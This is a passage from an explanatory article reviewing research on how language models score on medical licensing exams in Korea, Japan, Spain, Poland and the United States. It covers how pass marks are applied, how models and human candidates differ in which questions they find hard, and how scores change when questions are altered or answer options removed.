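Korea requires 60 percent overall to pass. MedGemma would have scored above that mark in both years if it had been tested only on text, as in many studies, but it failed both times with the images included.

Even the combined sets are incomplete. The 2022 set has 281 of the real examination's 320 questions. Choi and colleagues left out questions that the examining body had not released and questions with eight to ten options from which candidates must pick several. They applied the 60 percent rule to the rest. This is fair if a model would do as well on the missing questions, but questions with that many options and several right answers are hard to guess. A model that got all 39 missing questions wrong would need 68 percent on the other 281 to reach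 the 192 right answers that Korea requires.

Omitting whole exam papers does less harm than omitting individual questions. Pokrywka and colleagues left out all the Polish papers from 2021 and 2022 because the files were scans from which their program couldn't extract text. The remaining papers were complete, so the official pass mark still applied to them.

### More than one condition

The Korean rule also requires at least 40 percent on each part of the examination. Choi and colleagues applied this minimum to three parts. The first has only 20 questions, so a model needs to get eight right. Of the 51 models, 15 met all the conditions in 2022 and 20 did in 2023. Several others had a high enough total but scored below the minimum on the first part.

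The medical models Lingshu-32B and Hulu-Med-32B both scored 62.8 percent overall in 2022, but only Lingshu passed. It got exactly eight of the first 20 questions right, while Hulu-Med averaged 7.7 over three runs. In 2023 Hulu-Med got nine right and passed. With only 20 questions, chance decides many results this close to the pass mark.

Japan has stricter conditions for physicians, requiring 80 percent on the compulsory section and limiting the number of forbidden options a candidate can choose. Liu and colleagues cite these rules among their passing criteria. *JMed48k* could not apply the 80 percent rule because its questions are not labelled by section. It instead compared each model's score on the whole exam with the pass mark for the non-compulsory questions.

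This makes no practical difference for GPT-5, which scored 96 percent. It could matter for Lingshu 32B, which scored 74.4 percent, just above the typical pass mark of 73.7, or for Qwen3.5 VL 9B, which scored 76.1. Either model might have scored below 80 percent on the compulsory section and failed. The forbidden options matter more for safety. A doctor who scores 90 percent but would give a patient a fatal drug shouldn't pass, and a percentage score doesn't show whether a candidate chose a forbidden option.

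### Borrowed marks

All these studies used papers with an official pass mark, but many of the questions used to test models come from collections that were never an examination. MedQA, for example, is a widely used set of questions in the style of the American licensing examination. No panel has judged what a borderline candidate would score on it, and nobody has equated it with a real paper. When someone reports that a model "passed" such a set, the pass mark is usually the 60 percent that American candidates typically need on the real examination.

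The 60 percent figure applies to real papers, which the examining body builds to a plan and adjusts for difficulty. It is too low for an easier set of questions and too high for a harder one, which is roughly what happened with the radiologists' 90 percent mark.

Applying a pass mark from outside an examination can change which models pass. If someone had applied a 60 percent mark to the Japanese physicians' papers, on the grounds that medical examinations generally require about that, MedGemma 27B would have passed with 67.1 percent over five years, as would two versions of Hulu-Med with 65.1 and 68.5 percent. All three scored well below the typical official mark of 73.7 percent.

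A researcher without an official pass mark can compare the model with people who have answered the same questions, as Shelmerdine and colleagues did. This takes more work than quoting 60 percent as the pass mark, but the comparison holds even when the questions are unusually hard, because the difficulty affects the human scores too.

### A place in the Spanish ranking

Spain's MIR ranks candidates for training posts, so a model's score means little until it is converted to a rank. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues made this conversion and knew of no earlier study that had. They used 1,552 questions from the 2018 to 2025 exams to test Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The number before the B is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values set during training.

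The ministry stopped publishing individual results after the 2021 examination. The researchers therefore used summaries from the trade press, which give the average score and rank of the doctors who entered each specialty. They drew a curve through these points, read off a rank for each model, and counted a specialty as open to the model if its last place had gone to someone with the same rank or a worse one.

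| Model | Net score, 2023 | Estimated rank | Specialties open (of 45) | Net score, 2024 | Estimated rank | Specialties open (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 142.7 | 1,628 | 43 | 130.7 | 626 | 43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 137.3 | 2,284 | 43 | 129.3 | 719 | 43 |
| MedGemma-27B | 130.7 | 3,029 | 41 | 120.0 | 1,387 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 105.3 | 6,212 | 22 | 94.7 | 4,843 | 30 |

In 2023, Gemma's score would have been high enough for the last post in oral and maxillofacial surgery, in A Coruña, and MedGemma's for the last post in cardiology, in Mérida. Qwen3-8B's score would still have been high enough for a haematology post in Lleida.

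The ranks are rough estimates. The uncertainty in Gemma's 2023 score alone gives a range of ranks from 561 to 3,687. The 2024 curve has only 45 points and probably overstates how well every model ranks. A model has no university record to count towards the final mark, so the estimate in effect assumes a typical one.

The models' scores don't seem to come from memorised answers. A model that relied on memory should have done worse on the 2025 paper, which candidates sat in January 2026, after the release of all four models. Each model did slightly better on it than on the older papers, although that paper may just have been easier.

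### Confidence, reasons and images

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also found that the MIR's penalty for wrong answers gave the models no reason to leave their least confident answers blank. The gain from abstaining was zero in all 32 combinations of model and exam paper. Even with hindsight, leaving the least confident tenth of answers blank would have lowered the score in 28 of the 32 cases and raised it by at most 3.7 marks in the others.

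The models' confidence, which the researchers measured as the probability each assigned to its chosen option, gave some indication of whether an answer was right. For the three larger models, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80 percent of the time. But the models were far too confident, with average confidence between 91 and 99 percent and accuracy between 62 and 76 percent. MedGemma was a little less overconfident than Gemma, the model it was built from, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower.

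The researchers also checked whether right answers came with sound reasons. Spanish physicians publish commentaries on MIR questions, and some explain why each wrong option is wrong. For 108 questions with such explanations, the models had to say in one sentence why they would or wouldn't choose each option. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a larger language model, compared these reasons with the physicians' and labelled each one as the same, different but valid, or wrong.

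Qwen3-8B gave a wrong reason for rejecting at least one distractor in 38 percent of the questions it answered correctly. The share was 19 percent for Qwen3-14B, 15 percent for MedGemma and 13 percent for Gemma. On the question about the former smoker with clubbed fingertips, for example, MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer but rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that it is not usually associated with clubbing, when it is a classic cause. The answer earns full marks, but a student who read the explanation would learn something false. The models were just as confident when a reason was wrong, so a user couldn't have spotted these cases from the confidence.

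These percentages are probably somewhat too high. No physician has checked the grading, and the researchers found a clear mistake in it. One option in a question about kidney disease stated that heavy protein loss was unlikely. Three of the models rejected it because such loss is likely, the same reason the physician gave, but the grader marked them wrong. There is also no figure for human candidates, some of whom surely reject distractors for bad reasons too.

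The models also scored lower when asked for reasons. Gemma got 77 percent of these questions right when it only had to give a number, and 62 percent when it had to explain its answer. The other models lost four or five points. A hospital would normally want the explanation, so the number-only score may be too optimistic for its purposes.

In the last test, Gemma and MedGemma answered 171 questions that came with a picture, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. They answered each question once with the right picture, once with no picture, and once with the picture from another question.

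| Model | Right picture | No picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

The differences are small enough to be chance. Showing the models a picture changed between 13 and 20 percent of their answers, but it made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The models answered more than half of the questions correctly all three times from the text alone.

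The text of an exam question for physicians often describes the patient so fully that the picture adds little. *JMed48k* supports this with a similar test. Without the images, commercial models fell only from 87.5 to 81.8 percent on questions for physicians, but from 72.2 to 32.4 percent on questions for public health nurses, which mostly ask about charts. The models could use pictures, but they seldom needed them on the Japanese physicians' exam. Neither result shows that Gemma can read an X-ray, though a human candidate who scored 76 percent on the MIR would be expected to.

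### Where the models stand

The best models of 2025 score far above these marks. On the Korean sets, the five commercial models scored between 91 and 98 percent against a pass mark of 60, and all of them passed in both years. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 20 points above the typical pass mark for Japanese physicians. Dentistry was the hardest Japanese examination for them, and they still scored about 17 points above its pass mark. All these models would still pass under any reasonable treatment of left-out questions or borrowed marks.

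The choices still matter for smaller models, and whether a model reasons before answering can matter as much. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B comes in two versions of the same size, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. On the 2022 Korean set, the direct version scored 55 percent and failed, while the reasoning version scored 75 percent and passed. The two Qwen models in the Spanish study ran without this kind of reasoning.

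Medical training has not reliably predicted which small models pass. None of the eight medical models in *JMed48k* passed more than 28 of the 55 examinations, while a general model with 9 billion parameters passed 39. In Korea, only one of nine medical models passed in 2022.

A model that passes one country's examination may fail another's. Gemma-3-27B's score would have let it choose from 43 of Spain's 45 specialties in 2023, but it failed both Korean sets, with 59.4 and 57.5 percent. The Korean questions are in a different language, have five options instead of four, and include images much more often. It isn't possible to tell from the two studies which of these differences explains the results.

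## Whether models and candidates find the same questions hard

The Canadian panel read its items in order of difficulty for human candidates. It pictured a borderline graduate who gets most of the early items right and starts to miss more of the later ones. A total score describes such a graduate fairly well, because people with similar training tend to find the same items hard. A language model with the same total may have missed quite different items. Researchers can check this by comparing how often candidates and models answer each item correctly.

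### Four Spanish examinations

García-Hidalgo and colleagues made this comparison using Spain's January 2026 entrance examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, which had 839 valid items in total. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models from Anthropic (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each with a neutral prompt and an "expert" one, for 12 configurations in all. The best, GPT-5.2 at high effort, scored 94.8 percent, and the weakest, Claude Haiku, scored 85.2. The average candidate got 65.3 percent in medicine, 61.3 in pharmacy and 55.9 in nursing, counting blanks as wrong. Psychology has no published average.

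For each item, the researchers calculated the share of candidates who got it right, among those who answered it, and the share of the 12 model configurations that got it right. Both figures were available for 828 items. The rank correlation between them was 0.40 (95 percent interval 0.34 to 0.45), where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was lowest in medicine (0.30) and highest in psychology (0.49).

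The correlation was only 0.40, but it could hardly have been very high because the models scored so well. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 items correctly, so about four fifths of the items tie as the easiest for the models. Candidates found some of those 668 much harder than others, but the models' results don't distinguish between these items.

### Were the models just stronger candidates?

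To allow for this ceiling, the researchers simulated a panel of models that were more able than the candidates but found the same items hard. Each simulated model had the same advantage over the candidates on every item, measured on the Rasch scale. The researchers chose the size of the advantage so that the simulated panel's average score matched the real panel's.

Suppose the advantage is 2.5. An item that half the candidates get right has log-odds of 0 for them and 2.5 for the models, which gives each model a 92 percent chance of getting it right. An item that 30 percent of candidates get right gives each model an 84 percent chance. If the 12 answers are independent, all 12 will be right 39 percent of the time on the first item but only 12 percent on the second. Even a panel of very strong candidates should therefore sometimes miss the items that people find hardest.

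Across 2,000 simulations, the correlation averaged 0.63 and was always above 0.40. The simulated panels also produced about 51 items that every model answered correctly but fewer than half of the candidates did, compared with 147 in the real data. The result held when the researchers allowed for guessing, made every item separate strong from weak candidates more sharply, or changed the size of the advantage.

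So the ceiling explains much of the mismatch but not all of it. However, six of the twelve configurations are GPT-5.2, which probably knows much the same facts at every level of effort, so the panel may not behave like twelve separate candidates. If it behaves more like four, the chance that all of them succeed on the harder item in the example rises from 12 to 50 percent. A simulation that draws the answers independently, as models of this kind usually do, would then produce too few unanimous items, and the gap between 51 and 147 would partly be an artefact. García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that the configurations are related. They conclude only that the results don't fit the particular model they simulated, and that another model based on a single shared ability might still fit.

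They also ran each configuration only once, so their interval for the correlation accounts for variation in the choice of items but not in a model's answers to the same item. Switching from the neutral to the expert prompt lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.37 and changed each model's accuracy by less than a point, but that comparison tests the effect of prompt wording, not random variation between runs.

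Some of the models' difficulties came from the way the researchers ran the test. For medicine, they supplied the pictures, and the models got 89.9 percent of the items with pictures right, against 96.6 percent of the rest. For nursing and pharmacy, the program sent only the text, although candidates could also see the pictures, and the models got 71.2 percent of the items with pictures right, against 95.1 percent of the rest.

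### Traps and hints

The models gave 672 wrong answers, and in 63.7 percent of them they chose the same wrong option as most of the candidates who erred. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent, while choosing them in the same proportions as the candidates, who tend to favour the more plausible ones, would give 64.9 percent. By this measure the models' errors look like the candidates' errors, though they are much rarer.

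On 147 items, the candidates' most popular answer was wrong. Candidates got 24 percent of these items right. The models got 80 percent right, compared with 96 percent on the remaining items, so questions that mislead candidates also mislead models, though less often. Only 77 of these items are also among the 147 that candidates failed and every model passed.

The researchers also tested whether the models might be using hints in the wording. They trained a simple program on 11 surface features, such as the length and position of each option, and it picked the right answer 34.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Always choosing the longest option worked just as well, at 34.6 percent. On the medicine questions, the longest option was right for about 80 of 203 items, or 39.4 percent. Under the MIR's marking, choosing it every time would earn a candidate with no medical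 knowledge about 39 net marks, while blind guessing would earn roughly none.

The models don't seem to have relied on these hints. They did slightly better on the items that the program solved than on the rest (93.2 percent against 91.7), but candidates also found those items easier. After the researchers adjusted for this, the models' odds of answering correctly were slightly lower on the items with a useful hint, though the difference could be due to chance. The 11 features mostly concern option length, so a model could still be using subtler hints.

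García-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that their findings "caution against treating high model scores as equivalent evidence of human professional competence". This is a modest claim. They didn't test whether the examinations measure the same ability in models and people, because that would have required individual candidates' answers and they had only the totals for each option.

### American questions

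Two studies of American items found even weaker agreement. One of them, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on 667 retired USMLE items, each of which more than 300 medical students had answered. Difficulty estimated from the models' answers had a correlation of 0.13 with difficulty for the students. Of the third of items that students found hardest, 70 percent were solved by more than 90 percent of the models, compared with 76 percent of all items. Items that were hard for students were therefore barely harder for the models.

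Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as a weak student would. Most scores changed by less than a point, and GPT-4o's rose from 95.2 to 96.0 percent. Such an instruction evidently isn't enough to make a strong model a substitute for a panel's borderline candidate.

The USMLE items have been public since 2024, and models that had seen them in training would find the hard items as easy as the rest. But Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, found the same weak agreement on 370 items from the certifying examination for American physician assistants, whose difficulty figures are not public. For the 13 freely downloadable models they tested, the correlation between an item's difficulty for humans and whether a given model got it right or wrong ranged from about 0.08 to 0.27 on both examinations. The models that most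 resembled candidates were not the strongest ones, perhaps because a model that gets nearly everything right makes too few mistakes to show which items it finds hard.

Whether a single model answers a question correctly is a crude measure of how hard the question is for that model. When Xiong and colleagues instead used the probability that a model gave to the correct option, the best correlations with human difficulty rose to 0.33 for the USMLE and 0.39 for the physician assistants. Some models gave the correct option a lower probability on items that people find hard, even when they answered correctly.

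In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), the same researchers had Claude Opus 5 read several hundred items along with their difficulty for candidates and describe what the hard ones had in common. It listed misleading cues, closely competing options and, above all for the physician assistants, facts that the candidate has to remember because nothing in the question leads to them. Question length and the number of options mattered little. A system trained on an enormous amount of text should be good at recalling obscure facts, which may explain why models correctly answer some items that candidates get wrong. This remains a hypothesis, because a model produced the list, and giving it to other models didn't consistently improve their judgements of difficulty.

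### Two models with the same total

Item response theory is the family of statistical methods to which the Rasch model belongs. Like that model, the others relate the chance of a right answer to the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. A common version adds a third quantity, discrimination, which describes how sharply an item separates strong from weak test-takers:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

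Here θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is discrimination. If an item has a discrimination of 2, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above its difficulty has an 88 percent chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit below has a 12 percent chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62 and 38 percent, so the item separates the two test-takers less well.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, applied this method, which they call MedIRT, to 80 language models. They chose 1,100 questions from three existing collections, 100 for each of 11 topics in the USMLE Step 1 outline. They estimated each model's ability separately for each topic, on a scale where 0 is the average of the 80 models and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers, not from candidates', so the study compares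 models with each other and can't show whether they find the same questions hard as candidates do.

The ranking by ability was close to the ranking by raw accuracy. The top five models were the same in both, but there were differences lower down. GPT-4o ranked just above xAI's Grok 3 Mini in ability, although it got 58.6 percent right and Grok 3 Mini got 60.7, because it did better on the more informative questions. The method also found 15 questions that more able models were more likely to miss. The intended answer to one of them was "all of the above", but the other options were too imprecise for that to be right. Missing such a question lowers a model's raw accuracy.

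The more useful finding for pass marks is how uneven the models were. GPT-5, the strongest overall, led in seven of the 11 topics by the study's table of estimates (the text gives eight), but five models beat it on communication and social science. The best of these was Claude 3 Opus, which ranked 23rd overall. That particular lead is small enough to be luck. A comparison of two models with almost the same total is more telling:

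| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all topics | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Ability: communication and social science | 0.62 | 1.66 |
| Ability: muscles, bones and skin | 2.16 | 1.17 |
| Ability: digestive system | 1.66 | 0.74 |
| Ability: heart and circulation | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first three gaps in ability are each a little over twice their standard error, but they are the largest of 11, so luck probably accounts for part of their size. Still, the totals would not help someone choose between these models for a dermatology clinic.

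Broad ability still accounts for most of the differences among the 80 models. GPT-5 scored more than one standard deviation above average in every topic, and several of the weakest models scored more than one below average in every topic. Uneven performance across topics matters mainly when two models, or a model and a candidate, have similar totals, as they do when both score near a pass mark.

### The easy questions

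Models rarely fail questions that candidates find easy, which is the best argument that the two are alike. In the Spanish data, at least half of the models correctly answered each item that 80 percent or more of candidates got right, and all 12 configurations answered every item in the easiest tenth correctly. Li and colleagues likewise found no item in the easiest third for students that most of their models missed. The correlations were also positive for every examination, so the models found items somewhat harder when candidates did.

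The Spanish data had no items that were easy for people and hard for models, which is reassuring about strong models. But the simulated panel of stronger candidates produced no such items either, so we would expect the same result from any panel with such high scores. The Spanish data can't show how a model near the pass mark would do, because the weakest model in that study scored 85 percent.

*Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Cognition*, a study of the European Board of Ophthalmology's diploma examination, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the 60 percent pass mark on five of seven papers and came very close on the others. But it scored only 75 percent on the easy questions, where the human candidates scored 100 percent. This is evidence from only one model, and an old one.

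Suppose a 200-item paper has 100 items that candidates find easy and 100 that they find hard. A borderline graduate gets 85 of the easy items and 35 of the hard ones right, while an AI model gets 70 and 50. Both score 120, or 60 percent, and the Rasch model would give them the same ability because it uses only the total. It assumes that the items have the same relative difficulty for both, which is false here. The AI model does better on rare facts but misses twice as many questions on what nearly every graduate knows. If some of the easy items it missed are about recognising an emergency, the panel would not have wanted to pass the AI model.

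The model might also have the opposite profile, or one very like the graduate's, and still get the same total. The same doubt applies to Qwen3-8B, which roughly matched the average candidate's score of about 65 percent on the January 2026 MIR paper. If the questions the model got right were unrelated to those a typical candidate got right, exactly one of them would be right on about 45 percent of the paper. A hospital considering such a model could look up the questions that nearly all candidates answered correctly and check how many the model missed.

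## What happens to the scores when the questions are altered

Researchers can test what a model's score means by rewriting the questions so that the medicine stays the same but the model has to answer in a different way. A model that knows the medicine should keep most of its score. It will still lose some marks, as a human candidate would, because most rewrites make guessing harder.

### Every true statement, or none of the answers

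In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) altered about 26,000 questions from Polish final and specialist examinations, including the PES, and gave them to 21 freely downloadable models. They left out the leading commercial models because of the cost.

Many Polish questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options. One question has three statements about the side effects of chemotherapy, and statements 1 and 2 are true. The options are "1,2", "all of the above", "1,3", "2 only" and "3 only". The altered version has no options, and the model gets the mark only if it gives the numbers of all the true statements and no others.

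A blind guesser has a one in five chance on the original question but a one in seven chance on the altered version, because three statements can form seven different sets. With five statements, the chance would be one in 31. The original also rewards partial knowledge. Someone who knows that statement 1 is true and statement 3 is false can choose "1,2" without knowing anything about statement 2, because no other option fits. On the altered version, the same person has to guess about statement 2 and will be wrong half the time.

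Two other alterations also kept a fixed list of answers. In questions with options such as "answers A and B are correct", the researchers deleted those options and asked for every right answer. In other questions, they replaced the right answer with "none of the answers is correct". For example, one question describes a direct inguinal hernia, and the altered version offers four other kinds of hernia and "none".

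The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3 percent on the original questions and 47.0 percent on these altered versions. By the formula for known answers, a score of 77.3 percent on five-option questions corresponds to answering about 72 percent without guessing and guessing on the rest. With no lucky guesses on the altered questions, the model should still have scored about 72 percent. Losing lucky guesses therefore explains at most 6 of the 30 points. Losing chances to eliminate options explains some of the remainder, but the totals don't show how much.

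The table gives results on questions from the PES, which has a pass mark of 60 percent. It includes Llama-3.3-70B because that model scored 59.98 percent on the complete set of original PES questions.

| Alteration | Qwen3.5-122B, original | Qwen3.5-122B, altered | Llama-3.3-70B, original | Llama-3.3-70B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every true statement | 66.6% | 39.7% | 54.7% | 28.4% |
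| Give every right answer | 71.5% | 43.3% | 62.5% | 43.3% |
| "None of the answers is correct" | 74.2% | 39.1% | 60.9% | 8.7% |

Llama scored 8.7 percent, well below the score expected from blind guessing. It nearly always chose a wrong answer over "none", which would be dangerous in a clinic if the right diagnosis were missing from a list.

The "none" questions are also flawed, because "none" is always the right answer and a system that always chose it would score 100 percent. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored about 60 percent on the Polish versions, roughly twice its score on most of the originals, and Lasik and colleagues attribute this to a fixed preference for "none". The Peruvian study had the opposite problem, because its added "none of the above" option was always wrong. A fairer test would include both kinds of question.

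The researchers also restricted the models' output to option letters or statement numbers, so the models had to answer immediately. Models that can reason at length might have lost fewer marks.

Even the instructions affected the scores. An earlier version of the benchmark told models to reply in the form "Correct answer is B", and some models then leaned towards B. When the researchers removed the sample answer and restricted the output, the medical model Meditron3-70B's score on the unaltered questions rose from 16.8 to 55.8 percent. Qwen3.5-122B's score changed by less than a percentage point.

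### Answering without options

Lasik and colleagues also turned some questions into open ones, choosing only those that make sense without their options. Qwen3.5-122B again did best, with 63.1 percent. That is well above its score on the other altered questions, although the two sets contain different questions. Producing an answer may be easier than finding every true statement.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the open answers. To check its marking, six medical experts marked a sample of answers from four other models. On the 743 usable answers, the agreement between DeepSeek and the experts had a kappa of 0.649, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Given the published totals, this means they reached the same verdict on about 84 percent of the answers. DeepSeek accepted 270 of the answers, and the experts accepted 220. DeepSeek tended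 to accept answers that contained the expected words even if they also included a medical error, which the experts would penalise. The scores on the open questions are therefore probably somewhat too high.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on a much broader set of 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four public collections. Every model scored above 60 percent on the American licensing questions. They then withheld the options from 2,576 of the questions, leaving out the other 500 because their answers are always yes, no or maybe. The average for the twelve main models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent, and every model lost at least 23 points.

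The table shows six of the twelve. The last two columns give the average number of tokens per question (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), calculated from the study's cost records.

| Model | Score with options | Score without | Points lost | Tokens with options | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 1,620 | 490 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 1,680 | 400 |
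| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 1,690 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (Alibaba) | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 5,730 | 530 |
| MedGemma 27B (Google) | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 1,620 | 180 |
| MedGemma 4B (Google) | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 1,810 | 210 |

Guessing also explains little of the drop. An average of 82.3 percent on four-option questions corresponds to knowing about 76 percent of the answers, so losing lucky guesses accounts for about 6 of the 31 points.

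Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the answer options. They also suggest that medical models rely on the options more than general models do, since the scores of the two MedGemma models fell the most.

Some models may also have lost marks because they reasoned less before answering. The three models that lost the most marks also had the largest falls in token count, by a factor of roughly nine to eleven. Some of the fall in every model's count comes from changes to the prompts and questions, but these were the same for all the models. The differences between models probably come from how much each one wrote before answering. MedGemma 27B used 180 tokens per question, including the question itself, so it can hardly have reasoned at all. Part of its 37.6-point loss may therefore come from answering without working the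 problem out, which is unrelated to medical training.

Another problem is that Nananukul and Kejriwal, unlike the Polish team, kept questions that need their options. One asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing, and the expected answer is CRISPR. Without the options, a model could correctly name an older tool, such as zinc-finger nucleases, and be marked wrong. Another asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, and a model would have to guess which of many true statements the examiner had in mind.

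The marker was again a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. An independent licensed veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts. This agreement looks much better than in the Polish study, but the veterinarian saw each verdict and the reason for it before rating it, which makes agreement more likely.

How much models lose when the answer options are removed varies between sets of questions. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports that seven models averaged 57.0 percent on diagnoses without options. They fell from 79.7 to 44.3 percent on one set of skin cases, but lost only 14 points on MedMCQA, the Indian entrance questions.

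Removing the answer options doesn't always lower scores. *ClinEdge* (2026) presented six difficult real cases to seven models, both as multiple-choice and as open questions. In 16 of the 42 pairings of model and case, the model passed one version and failed the other. In ten of those 16, it passed the open version. Six of the ten came from a single case about the neck, which all seven models passed as an open question but only one passed as multiple choice. With so few cases, the experiment can't show which format is easier, but it shows that a multiple-choice result on a case can be wrong in either direction.

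### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, created an examination that nobody could have studied for. A physician invented an organ, the Glianorex, and described its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote four-option questions about it, 488 in total. The researchers also had the questions translated into French.

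On a test about an imaginary subject, models that had never seen the textbooks averaged 63.8 percent, above the 60 percent pass mark common in medical examinations. Two physicians each scored 27 percent on a sample of 100 questions, which is what guessing would produce.

To find out how, the researchers studied the written reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored about 70 percent. It sometimes invented facts about the organ, and sometimes assumed that an imaginary autoimmune disease would behave like real ones, which occasionally led it to the right answer. It also used exam technique, such as choosing the most specific option because specific answers are often correct. When the researchers removed the questions and showed only the options, it still scored 46.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A rule based only on popular answers scored 28 percent on the Indian questions,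 though the question sets differ. The length of the options didn't explain the model's choices.

The models' high scores can't come from remembered facts about the organ, because it had just been invented. The test is much weaker evidence about official examinations, because language models wrote the questions and the wrong options, and may have left patterns that other language models pick up more easily than doctors do. The physicians who checked the sample rated its quality at nearly 7 out of 7, but they were judging how well the questions read, which doesn't show whether the wording hints at the answer. An examining body that writes its own wrong options and checks them against candidates' answers should leave fewer such hints. In the Spanish examinations, the simple program that used only surface features scored 34 percent.

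Griot and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on the American-style questions in MedQA tended to do better on the Glianorex questions. They suggest that some of the progress on medical benchmarks may come from better pattern recognition. But better general reasoning, which is also useful to a doctor, would produce the same correlation.

### Shuffled options

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, kept the multiple-choice format and changed the options. They tested five large models, including OpenAI's o1, and three small ones on four public question sets. For the large models they used 100 questions that all five had answered correctly, so any wrong answer after an alteration was a drop from a perfect score. They chose a separate set for the small models in a similar way. Each model answered every question five times, and they scored its most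 common answer.

The researchers made three kinds of change, each with an easier and a harder version:

- They shuffled the options, or expanded the list to 26 by adding options from other questions.
- They asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, with the other options visible or hidden.
- They replaced the right answer with "none of the above", or removed it and told the model in the instructions to reply that way if nothing fitted.

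The large models mostly kept their answers when the researchers shuffled the options, and only some of them lost marks when the list of options was longer. The small models lost many more marks. Wen and colleagues infer that the small models had memorised answers without applying their knowledge. That is possible, but a model that favours a particular letter would also change its answers when the options move.

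They also note that the small models did better on the true-or-false versions than on the shuffled ones, and take this as a sign that the knowledge was there. But some of that improvement comes from the format, since a guess on a true-or-false question has a 50 percent chance of being right.

Every model did badly when the right answer was missing from the options. When "none of the above" appeared only in the instructions, most models got less than 40 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. This fits the Polish results. The drop was larger for models without built-in reasoning, which supports the suspicion that having to answer immediately lowered the Polish models' scores.

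### Whether the models had seen the questions

High scores could also come from memorised questions. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models given further training on medical questions could reproduce 14 to 21 percent of the answer options that researchers had removed.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for such traces by showing models only the options and asking them to write the question. A judge model accepted between 9 and 27 percent of the attempts, and the strongest models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions. These models may have remembered the questions or worked them out from the options, since a list of four kinds of anaemia, for example, suggests that the question is about anaemia.

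The evidence suggests that the models worked out the questions instead of recalling them. Another model checked 120 of the accepted reconstructions twice, and each time it judged that 107 followed from the options and standard medical knowledge. Neither check found a distinctive detail of the original, such as an unusual fact about the patient, but this is limited evidence because the researchers had told the models not to invent patient details. In a stricter test, the researchers gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked it to finish them word for word. Of 2,160 attempts, only 10 came close to the original text when the prompt named the collection, and 4 when it didn't.

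The models scored higher on questions they could rebuild, by 7 points with answer options and by 14 without. But questions that are easier to answer are also easier to rebuild. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, the link between rebuilding it and answering it correctly disappeared. Even on questions they couldn't rebuild, the models averaged 81 percent with options, so memorised questions can't account for most of their scores.

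The Polish team searched the web for questions from one final examination for medical graduates and one PES sitting. Of 194 pages found for the final examination, 169 contained the question, but only 36 also gave the right answer. The answers were often behind a paywall. The team found no PES question with its answer. They also tested whether six models could pick the original wording of a question from altered copies. The results suggested some exposure to the 2015 and 2020 exam papers, but about as much to the 2026 paper, which the models can't have seen in training, so the quiz was probably also measuring something else, such as which wording sounded more natural.

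These checks mostly look for exact wording, so they would not detect that a model had learned the fact behind a question from a revision website that phrased it differently. But medical students learn this way too, and nobody calls it cheating unless they have seen the exam paper itself. The better safeguard is to test models on an exam written after their release, and the four small models in the Spanish study kept up their scores on one.

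### What human candidates lose

Defenders of the models could reply that people also do worse without options. A candidate who has learned to look for an answer in the list may struggle when it isn't there. If doctors' scores would fall as much as the models' did, the lower scores would show only that the new questions are harder.

Most of these studies don't show how people would score on the altered questions. No candidates took the altered Polish questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite human scores only for multiple choice. Wen and colleagues expected people to cope well with their alterations, but didn't test any. Griot and colleagues gave doctors the same fictional questions as the models, but only with both the question and the options visible.

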